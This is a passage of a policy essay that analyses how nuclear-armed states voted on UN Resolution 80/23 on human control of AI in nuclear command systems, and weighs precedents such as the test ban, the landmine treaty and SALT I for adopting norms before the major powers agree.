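Mexico had already made substantial concessions to win votes. Switzerland praised it for narrowing and balancing the text during the consultations. Egypt, which wanted a stronger commitment to disarmament, regretted the same changes and added that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". No nuclear-armed state voted yes. The concessions may have turned some noes into abstentions, but nobody can check that without knowing how those states would have voted on the earlier drafts.

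### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against Resolution 80/23 and three abstained. On the same day, the General Assembly passed a broader resolution, 80/58 on AI in the military domain, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Four nuclear-armed states voted against it. The other five (Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan) either supported it or did not vote.

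| State | 80/23, AI in NC3 | 80/58, military AI in general | Main objection to 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Too little about AI's benefits |
| Britain and France | No | Neither no nor abstention | Too little about AI's benefits |
| Russia | No | No | Too early, and in the wrong forum |
| Israel and North Korea | No | No | None given in their speeches on other nuclear texts |
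| China | Abstained | Neither no nor abstention | Much like the other powers', by a second-hand account |
| India | Abstained | Neither no nor abstention | Concepts unclear, and AI might improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Neither no nor abstention | Other nuclear risks of AI left out, and differences between states ignored |

Russia made the fullest case against the resolution. Its delegate told the First Committee that separating AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that the subject was extremely sensitive, so states with nuclear weapons should do most of the discussing. The delegate also called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, and said that any declaration made without agreed language would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

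Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states explains both of its no votes better than concern about definitions does. That concern is reasonable, since the promises made so far differ in scope, as did the speeches of governments that voted yes. But one of Russia's votes was against Resolution 80/58, in which the Assembly called a meeting where governments could have worked on shared concepts. A government worried mainly about definitions would have had reason to support that meeting. Talks among nuclear-armed states have not produced anything on AI either, since the Shenzhen declaration left it out.

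In the same speech, Russia opposed a proposed UN group of experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament. It said it would not take part and would give no weight to anything the group wrote without Russian experts, so negotiators would have to start over. Russia would probably respond the same way to a definition of human control written without its participation.

France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers on 31 October. Its statement covered nine nuclear texts and included three sentences on this resolution. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments could not support the resolution because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 wording on human control.

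The complaint about benefits is accurate, but it probably does not explain the three no votes on its own. The preamble mentions AI's potential only for disarmament, for example in checking that states keep their commitments. It does not mention better early warning, which is the main reason to want AI in NC3. But other governments with much the same complaint did not vote no. Australia and Switzerland wanted more on the opportunities and voted yes, while Japan and India abstained.

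Scope may have mattered more, since the 2022 formula covers only critical actions, whereas the Assembly demanded control over every NC3 system. The three governments repeated their own wording immediately after rejecting the Assembly's, though they did not give scope as a reason. Mennesson and Harjani suggest another motive, that the powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. This is plausible for all three. The United States may also have been acting on a general distaste for UN texts, as it voted that autumn against a resolution on the nuclear test ban and against the expert group on verification.

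India's delegate, explaining its vote, promised the First Committee on 3 November that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Like the statement by Biden and Xi, this covers only the launch decision. The delegate also said that AI in NC3 was a complex subject whose concepts governments understood differently, that AI might improve NC3, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India thus shared Russia's concern about definitions and the Western concern about benefits, but it abstained.

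China's and Pakistan's reasons are known less directly, from Mennesson and Harjani's summary. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. This is vague, because Russia and the Western three gave quite different reasons, though the context suggests the Western one. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks of AI in the nuclear field beyond NC3, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose. The second objection could be a serious obstacle to any common rule. A smaller nuclear power may think that secrecy about its command posts protects them from attack, and that publishing its doctrine would endanger it more than publishing U.S. doctrine would endanger the United States.

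Israel's and North Korea's reasons for voting no are less clear. Both explained their positions on other nuclear texts in the First Committee, but neither speech dealt with AI. Neither state has promised any form of human control. They may object to the rule itself, or only to the Assembly discussing their weapons at all. North Korea's delegate told the committee that no resolution should put its right to have nuclear weapons "on the table of discussion".

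### What outlasted an election

The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, and against its successor, Resolution 80/58, in 2025, under Trump. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Klare connects this position with Trump's call for American dominance in AI.

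The resolution's main practical step was an informal three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, after which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, would write a factual summary for the First Committee. The meeting had no power to control anything, so the Trump administration presumably objected to where such meetings might lead. Its delegate made a similar point about disarmament in the First Committee, saying the obstacle was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the refusal of China and Russia to take part in meaningful arms control.

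The promise about nuclear command has done better. Biden's officials agreed the 2022 formula with France and Britain, and Trump's officials repeated it with the same two countries in October 2025, after Britain had also changed its governing party. The joint statement removes most of the doubt about whether the United States still held to the formula, at least in autumn 2025.

The same administration therefore abandoned the UN process but kept the promise. A likely reason is that keeping it requires very little. The American military already plans to have people make these decisions, and no outsider can ask for proof. This example also covers only one change of president. The commitment would face a harder test if a future administration wanted to automate a step the formula covers, and no government has publicly been in that position yet.

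A second vote on AI in NC3 would show whether any state had changed its position. Paragraph 4 of Resolution 80/23 allowed for one in the autumn of 2026. No successor text or vote from that session has been found, though one may exist. The first resolution remains on record without a new vote, but if the sponsors dropped the subject after a year, they would lose the chance to win over abstainers such as Japan and India.

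### The NPT conference of 2026

A better opportunity came in April and May 2026, when the members of the NPT met in New York to review the treaty. The United States, Britain and France had called the treaty the foundation of their approach to disarmament. The conference works by consensus, so any wording it adopted on human control would have had the consent of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states. It would not have covered the other four nuclear-armed states, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

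The first draft of the review conference's outcome document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. It also mentioned measures against the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with command and control. The fourth revision contained none of this wording, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The UN's account does not identify the governments that proposed or opposed the wording. It compares only the first draft with the fourth revision, so the wording could have been removed at any stage between them.

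The phrase on human control may have been removed because a government, possibly a nuclear power, objected to it, or because it appeared among measures that several governments disliked. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, was shortening the whole text to find a version everyone could accept. The section on disarmament lost much of its strongest language, including passages on no first use and criticism of growing arsenals.

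The wording that replaced the reference to human control was closer to what the nuclear powers say they want. The fourth revision had more on crisis communications and contacts between militaries, and it called for discussions of both the risks and the benefits of emerging technologies. The three Western nuclear powers had complained in October that Resolution 80/23 neglected the benefits. The American delegate said at the end that the United States had been prepared to accept this version. We can't tell from that statement whether it would have refused a version that included human control.

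The conference then failed over a different dispute, between the United States and Iran. The two had clashed from the first morning, when the American delegation objected to Iran's election as a conference vice-president. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) reports that Australia, France, Germany and Britain supported the objection. Iran was also at war with two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, which had attacked it on 28 February. Early drafts dealt at length with Iran's breaches of its inspection obligations and with the attacks on its nuclear sites. By the fourth revision, these passages had been replaced by a single paragraph in brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. It included a line that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

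Last-minute efforts to settle this failed, and Viet did not submit the document for adoption. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, and Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of misusing the conference to justify their attack. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome, and the next will be in 2031.

AI does not appear to have contributed to the failure. Iran had voted for Resolution 80/23 and told the First Committee that nobody should ever delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems, so its position on human control was closer to the majority's than to that of the United States. Even if the two countries had settled their dispute on the last day, the outcome document would not have mentioned human control, because that wording had already been removed.

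### The ban treaty's members

The ban treaty's members had no such difficulty at their own first review conference, held in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. In their declaration, they warn that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the risks, and they call on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Because the members named early warning, their call clearly covers the sensors and software that raise an alarm, whereas Resolution 80/23 refers only to command, control and communications.

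The 75 members that attended, all of which have renounced nuclear weapons, adopted the declaration by consensus, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observer countries. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

The declaration would have been hard for them to accept even if they had come, because it also attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. A government that bases its security on deterrence cannot endorse that, whatever it thinks about AI. Mexico was more careful in 2025 with Resolution 80/23, which describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as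 the only absolute guarantee against their use but does not mention the ban treaty or condemn deterrence.

The powers have also tried to keep the ban treaty from having any legal effect on them. In October 2025 the Western three rejected any argument that it contributes to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Israel and Pakistan took the same position in the First Committee, and India said the treaty did not bind it. A call for human control in one of the treaty's documents is therefore unlikely to become law for any of these states.

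The treaty may still have some political influence. Mexico has used its meetings to keep AI in nuclear weapons systems under discussion. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that a Mexican diplomat spoke about the subject at a forum linked to the conference. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues that the conference has already affected governments that stayed away. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear-test veterans, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing fits her argument, but both countries have faced domestic pressure over these claims for years. Compensating test victims also does not limit what a military may build.

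### Rejecting the norm or rejecting the resolution

One way to read this record is that the nuclear-armed states reject the norm itself. None of them voted for Resolution 80/23, even after Mexico had softened it. Four voted against a general text on military AI that led only to a meeting. Human control also disappeared from the NPT document, although five of them are full members of that forum and any of the five could have insisted on keeping it. On this reading, their promises of human control mean little, and their votes are a better guide to what they will accept.

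Alternatively, they may accept the core of the norm, that a human makes the launch decision, but object to the forum and the wider scope. The evidence for this is good for four countries. The United States, Britain and France repeated their promise in the statement rejecting the resolution, and India made such a promise in the speech explaining its abstention. It would be odd for governments that opposed the principle to affirm it while explaining why they did not support the resolution. The evidence for China is slightly weaker. It agreed to human control of the decision in 2024 and did not vote against either resolution, but its reasons in 2025 are known only from secondhand accounts.

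Russia could fit either reading. It objected only to the timing, forum and definitions, and never argued that machines should make nuclear decisions. But unlike India, it did not rule that out. For Israel and North Korea, there is no other evidence to weigh against their votes.

The wording was dropped at the NPT conference, which counts against the second reading. If the forum had been the only problem, the five powers should have been willing to affirm human control in a treaty body they all support. They may have objected to the scope of the phrase, since "human control over nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them, or it may have been cut as part of a general trimming of the text. The second reading still seems more likely for most of the nine, but the case for it would be much stronger if one of the five had fought to keep the phrase, and there is no sign that any did.

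A text written by the nuclear-armed states, limited to the launch decision and with no request to publish anything, would test which of the two readings is right. It would meet nearly all the objections they have raised, so a state that refused to sign could hardly blame the forum or the scope. It would also show where agreement now ends, because it would leave the rest of NC3 to each government's discretion.

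## The case for setting a rule before agreement

Mexico and the other sponsors of Resolution 80/23 did not wait for the nuclear-armed states to write a text of their own. The argument for acting first assumes that AI will be harder to remove from NC3 once commands have installed it, that a stated rule changes behaviour even among states that did not vote for it, that broad support puts growing pressure on the holdouts, and that governments can strengthen a weak first text later. Together, these premises support adopting even a weak rule now, but each is open to a serious objection.

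### Removing AI once it is installed

When a command adopts a tool for merging sensor data, it trains officers on the merged display, and their skill at reading the separate sensors fades. It may cut the analysts whose work the tool now does, and contractors will design the next system around the tool's output. If one side can assess a warning in seconds, its rivals will plan for an opponent that fast, and neither side will want to slow down first. Automation in nuclear command can last a long time. Perimeter was still in place at least twenty years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which built it.

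Software may not be so hard to remove, however. A military command can switch off a program, or run it alongside the old procedure for years, far more easily than it can replace a radar. Perimeter may have lasted simply because Russian leaders still want it.

The nuclear-armed states might soon accept a rule about the launch decision, but that rule alone would not reduce the danger of lock-in, because there is no serious proposal to automate that decision. Dependence on AI will grow in warning, planning and communications, where armed forces want it. The danger of lock-in is therefore a reason to set an early rule for all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but no nuclear-armed state has accepted a rule that broad.

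### Restraint by states that did not vote for the rule

Governments sometimes follow a rule that they never accepted. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), an influential political science article, offers three motives. Leaders want other governments and their own citizens to regard them as legitimate, want their country to belong to a group of states, and want to be well thought of. Officials with a minority view can also cite a norm to win arguments within their own government. For example, an American officer who distrusted an automated warning tool could point out that the president would have to defend the tool to allies.

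Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the excuses that governments make. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if nobody had thought mines were wrong. Four nuclear-armed states likewise affirmed human control in their speeches on Resolution 80/23, although they declined to support the text and did not have to address the point. Some norm about nuclear decisions therefore already exists among states that did not vote yes.

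But an excuse does not show that a government has changed its behavior, and Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately distinguish the two. States may hold back only when it suits them. *Experts* (Losey, 2025), an article in Defense News, reports that specialists agree new American nuclear tests would lead other countries to test too, which would help them catch up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* makes a similar point about destroying satellites, as its title indicates. In both fields, a purely self-interested government might show the same restraint without any norm. The way to tell whether norms or interests explain the restraint is to see what governments do when their interests change.

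### How many states, and which ones

The claim that broad support puts pressure on holdouts draws on Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage account of how norms spread. In the first stage, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs persuade governments to take up a new idea. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and his efforts led to the first Geneva Convention. Many norms never get past this stage. In the second, a "norm cascade", governments adopt the norm because others have, even where nobody at home is demanding it. In the third, states take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

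Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that the tipping point between the first two stages seldom comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or can predict where it will.

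It also matters which states adopt the norm. Critical states are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. In the campaign against landmines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. France and Britain both produced them, and their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban may have helped start the cascade later that year. A norm needs some critical states but not all of them. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to join the mine ban.

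Resolution 80/23 won yes votes from 61% of UN members, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm usually needs before it spreads quickly. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states, the only ones that could hand a nuclear decision to a machine, voted yes. Finnemore and Sikkink do not require all nine to support the norm, so it might be enough for Britain and France to change their minds, as it perhaps was on landmines.

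Even the 61% is less impressive than it looks. El Salvador, one of the resolution's sponsors, has no nuclear command to keep under human control, so its vote was a statement about what other countries should do, whereas a country that adopted women's suffrage changed its own law.

The count of critical states looks quite different for the narrower norm that a human makes the launch decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised this in some form, so most of the critical states already support it, but they have no common text.

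Votes in the General Assembly may not build much pressure for the wider norm. Governments conform to the expectations of states whose opinion they value, and Russia probably cares more about what China thinks than about what Austria thinks. Nuclear-armed states also have a security motive for resisting, which governments did not have when they considered letting women vote. The subject also makes the norm harder to spread. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms against injuring innocent people spread most easily when only a short chain of events connects the cause to the harm. That connection is obvious in a photograph of a child who has stepped on a mine, but the harm from a badly chosen threshold in a warning filter takes a lot of explaining, and nobody can point to a victim.

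### Starting with a weak text

Resolution 80/23 leaves "control" undefined, and its sponsors presumably hope to define it later. Even a weak text gives diplomats wording to build on and puts the issue on the agenda. Age also helps, since norms that have survived years of challenges tend to be more effective, according to research that Finnemore and Sikkink review.

The same research finds that clear and specific norms do better than ambiguous ones, and a baseline is vague by design. When a text is vague, every government can say that it complies, so none has much reason to reopen the question. Partial success can also reduce the demand for more. In 1963, after protests about the health effects of nuclear tests, a treaty banned them in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The nuclear powers then went on testing underground (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). Governments did not agree on a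 text banning all tests until 1996, 33 years after the first treaty, and moving the tests out of sight may well have made the wait longer.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Another text, adopted in 1963, became stronger much faster. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could then have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and both had said publicly that they did not intend to. Mexico, which would introduce Resolution 80/23 six decades later, had been pressing for a ban at disarmament talks in Geneva. That October the General Assembly adopted by acclamation a resolution calling on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made this binding in very similar words.

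This is probably the best precedent for acting first with a non-binding text. But both critical states had agreed before the Assembly acted, so the text recorded an existing understanding between them. Neither gave up much, since a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than a bomb in orbit.

The treaty's wording still left a gap, even though "in orbit" is far easier to define than "human control". Within a few years the Soviet Union, one of the two main parties, deployed a missile that would fly part of the way round the Earth before dropping its warhead. The US government accepted that this did not break the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit.

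The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has now lasted almost sixty years, though the consensus around it has weakened. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. Russia denied this, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that in autumn 2025 the United States and Israel voted against the UN General Assembly's general text on preventing an arms race in space, which had passed without a vote since 2020. There is no public evidence that any country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

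### The test ban

Most of the critical states also supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the start. The General Assembly had unanimously asked for negotiations in 1993. China and France strained the talks by insisting on finishing a last series of tests. But by September 1996 all five NPT nuclear-weapon states had stopped testing, and they signed the treaty on the day it opened. India refused to sign the treaty. It had blocked agreement in Geneva, where the talks worked by consensus, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

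The treaty has never entered into force because all 44 states it names must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. The drafters in effect gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's legal force.

Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions by 1996, over half of them American. Since then, only India (1998), Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006 to 2017) have tested openly, and none of the three had signed the treaty. As of October 2026, the treaty had 188 signatures and no state was openly violating it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

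Nuclear testing provides good evidence that a rule can restrain states that reject it. India and Pakistan have not tested for 28 years, though neither has signed the treaty that bans testing. Self-interest explains American restraint well, because the United States has the most test data and so gains the most when everybody stops. It explains India's restraint less well, because India has tested only a few times and would learn a lot from testing again. Fear of sanctions or of a Pakistani response may have held India back, but governments impose sanctions for testing partly because they regard it as wrong.

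This restraint has been under strain since 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted to match the American position. In autumn 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that testing is the Department of Energy's job, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether he meant explosions. Russia said it would test if the United States did.

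Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). In 2026 the US government alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020, but data from the international monitoring network are inconclusive. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American researchers have since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect hidden tests of this kind. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the accusations and denials are themselves signs of a norm, because governments would not need to deny testing if nobody objected to it.

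Other countries resisted the American change of course. The United States was the only country to vote against the Assembly's annual resolution on the test ban in 2025. At the NPT conference the following spring, the great majority of members insisted on keeping support for the treaty in the final draft, over strong American opposition, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). France also persuaded the United States and Britain to join it in endorsing talks on better ways to monitor testing. The final draft no longer contained the reference to human control, however. One difference is that the test ban had thirty years of practice and a working monitoring system behind it, whereas the resolution on AI was five months old.

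More countries have joined the treaty in the meantime, with a 179th ratifying it shortly before its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, according to the Russian newspaper article *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026). But the United States has not moved towards ratification, and Russia, which blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force, has not restored its own ratification. A year after Trump's order, the United States had not carried out a test explosion. Pressure from the treaty's many members may have made one politically harder, though opposition in Congress and among the American public probably matters more to a president.

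### Anti-satellite missiles

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the Earth's surface and smash into a satellite. A Russian test five months earlier had left at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. No international law prohibited such tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The State Department said that many parties would be able to check the promise (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022). That is not true of a promise about software inside a nuclear command.

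Only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever conducted these anti-satellite tests, according to Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The pledge not to conduct them therefore began with one of the four critical states, the United States, which had already shown that its own weapon worked. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same pledge within seven months. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to encourage all countries to join them. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, according to SpaceNews.

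Far more governments voted for the text than made the promise. Six months after the vote, advocates were still trying to persuade more governments to make it. By about 2025, 37 had joined the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, but Russia, China and India had not. So 80% of UN members endorsed the norm but only about 20% adopted it, which is still short of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third. The 118 votes for Resolution 80/23 are also endorsements that require little of the governments that cast them.

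The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) compared governments' reasons for their votes on the 2022 text and found that some supported it as a step towards binding law. No treaty has followed. The study also found that governments on both sides cited the text's narrowness. A narrow rule is easier to accept but also easier to dismiss for what it leaves out. Mexico may face the same difficulty, since Pakistan complained that Resolution 80/23 ignored the nuclear risks of AI outside NC3.

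There appears to have been no destructive test of this kind since the Russian one in November 2021, but this is weak evidence that the pledge has restrained anyone, because such tests were always rare. The Arms Control Association counted 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all types between 1968 and early 2022, or about three every ten years. If tests happened at random at that rate, nearly a quarter of five-year periods would have none. The evidence is weaker still if the tests have little military value to begin with.

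### Landmines

The governments behind the Mine Ban Treaty went ahead without the major powers. UN talks on mines worked by consensus and had produced only modest limits, because the states that used mines most would not accept more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. By the following May, about 60 states supported a ban, close to a third of all states. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, including Britain and France. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

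For a long time the decision looked right. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Although the major powers stayed outside the treaty, the norm had some effect on one of them, the United States. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes how the United States behaved for years much like a member. It made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and did not transfer any until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance. Russia and Myanmar, also outside the treaty, were much less restrained.

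Russia's invasion of Ukraine led some of its neighbours to reconsider whether they needed mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members say its terms do not allow, and researchers have found that Ukraine is using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. The researchers also found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the 2022 policy restricting American use of mines. US commanders may now decide where and when to use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

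The five countries that left behaved as though they recognised the norm. They explained themselves in the First Committee and abstained on its landmine resolution rather than voting against it. Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime. All five still left, so even if a government feels it must justify itself, that is poor evidence that it will keep to a rule when its security seems to be at stake.

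The treaty still binds 162 countries, including Norway, which also borders Russia, so the damage to the ban as a whole is limited. But most of its members do not expect an invasion, while every nuclear-armed state keeps its weapons because it fears some rival. The behaviour of Poland and Finland is therefore a better guide to how nuclear-armed states would treat a rule about nuclear command than the behaviour of the 162 that remain.

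### Which premises hold, and when

| Rule | Critical states on board at the start | Later behaviour of holdouts | Stronger text since |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit (1963) | Both | No critical state held out | Binding treaty in 1967 |
| No nuclear tests (1996) | Five signed, India refused | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, then stopped | None, and the treaty is not in force |
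| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests (2022) | One of four | No known tests, but little reason to test | None |
| No anti-personnel mines (1997) | Britain and France, but not the United States, Russia or China | The United States mostly held back until 2024, Russia did not | None needed, as the ban was complete from the start |

The cases best support the premise that a rule can restrain states outside it. India's long halt in testing and American restraint on landmines are hard to explain without a norm. In each case, though, the state gave up fairly little by holding back. Restraint on landmines broke down among countries that feared an enemy who had never accepted the rule. A nuclear-armed state would give up little by keeping a human at the launch decision, but it would find it much harder to forgo faster warning if it believed that a rival already had it.

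Broad support has achieved less than the argument for acting first requires. It has isolated the United States on testing and helped to keep the test ban in the NPT draft. But it has not brought Russia or China into the anti-satellite pledge, or the United States, Russia or China into the mine ban. The United States and China signed the test ban at the start but still have not ratified it. Britain and France did change sides on landmines in mid-1997, while governments were still negotiating the treaty and a newcomer could influence it. This is only one example, but it suggests that holdouts are easier to win over before a text is final. Resolution 80/23 leaves much undefined, so there is still plenty to negotiate.

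Time alone does not seem to make a weak text stronger. Governments strengthened one quickly in one case, when both of the states that mattered wanted a ban and expected to lose nothing by it. Without those conditions, the complete test ban took 33 years to negotiate, and the anti-satellite pledge remains only a pledge. On landmines, the weak rules in the UN forum did not develop into a ban, and campaigners had to start again elsewhere.

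The premise about lock-in is the hardest to judge from history. Governments banned weapons in orbit before anyone had put them there, and the ban held, but hardly anyone had wanted such weapons. Armies had used landmines for generations, yet 94 countries have destroyed their stocks. States can therefore give up an established weapon, but a stockpile is a poor comparison for software that shapes how a whole organisation works. These four rules are also well known, so the sample is biased towards success, and nobody keeps a list of the proposals that won a majority in the General Assembly and then disappeared.

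A rule limited to the launch decision is much like the ban on weapons in orbit. The states that could break such a rule have mostly said that they do not want to, and writing it down now would require little of them. A rule for all of NC3 has much weaker precedents. Each of the four earlier rules had at least one critical state supporting it at the start, but Resolution 80/23 has none. Britain and France are the most likely to change that, because they already promise human control of more than the launch decision and Britain made its anti-satellite pledge before the Assembly had voted on one.

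## The case for waiting, and what delay has cost

Most nuclear-armed states already promise human control of the launch decision, so their diplomats can fairly ask what a vote adds when none of them votes yes. Those who agree with Russia that the debate on Resolution 80/23 was premature can go further and argue that a rule from outside the nuclear-armed states is worse than no rule, because those states will ignore it and a good rule will then be harder to write.

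### Why consent might have to come first

When a government helps write a rule, its military staff check the drafts against their own plans, remove what they could not carry out, and learn what they will have to change. The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made this part of a general theory in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that states keep most of their treaties because they sign only those that serve their interests, and because long negotiations change how officials see those interests. The theory fits nuclear command well because only the nine nuclear-armed governments know how their systems work, so outsiders could easily demand something that no command can deliver. For example, a rule requiring human control over all of NC3, read literally, might forbid software that reroutes a message around a jammed relay in a fraction of a second.

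The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is a poor measure of success if states sign only what suits them, because they will then behave much as they would have without the rule. The nine nuclear-armed states could comply fully with a rule on launch decisions that they drafted themselves and still automate everything around the decision.

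An agreement written early can also lock in a bad definition. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas, before such shells were in use. In April 1915 Germany, which had accepted the ban, released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. Resolution 80/23 may have a similar gap, because its phrase "autonomously initiate decisions", read narrowly, does not cover a program that recommends a launch to a president.

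But Germany had agreed to the wording of the 1899 Hague declaration, so consent did not prevent the loophole. The drafters had described one way of delivering gas when they could have banned its use altogether, as governments did in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Waiting improves definitions only if the technology becomes stable enough for diplomats to describe, and AI has not yet become that stable.

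Supporters of waiting also fear that if powerful states openly ignore a rule, everyone will come to see rules as optional. The evidence for this is thin. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025 and the mine ban nine months later. The first departure could have made the second easier, but fear of Russia explains both equally well. How states treat a non-binding General Assembly text is also a weak test of their respect for law.

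Finally, a lopsided vote may make opponents less willing to join later. When 122 states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. Officials who have said "never" in public find it awkward to reconsider. However, all three countries had stayed away from the negotiations, so the vote probably did not change their minds.

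### SALT I and the warheads it did not count

The argument for waiting should be strongest when only two states matter and both negotiate and sign. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In May 1972, after two and a half years of talks, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

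The Interim Agreement froze launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. The United States had 1,054 silos and could have up to 710 tubes, while the Soviet Union had about 1,600 silos and could have up to 950 tubes. Nixon's government could accept the lower numbers partly because the agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), a technology in which it was ahead. MIRVs let one missile release several warheads at different targets.

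American forces therefore grew a great deal under a cap that they never broke. Before MIRVs, the 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes then in service held 1,710 missiles, or 1,710 warheads if each missile counts as one. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land missiles had three warheads each and 496 of the submarine missiles had about ten, while the other 664 missiles still counted as one each:

(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 664 = 7,274

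The number of launchers had not changed, but the number of warheads had roughly quadrupled. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. Its missile warheads increased from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to about 9,400 in 1990.

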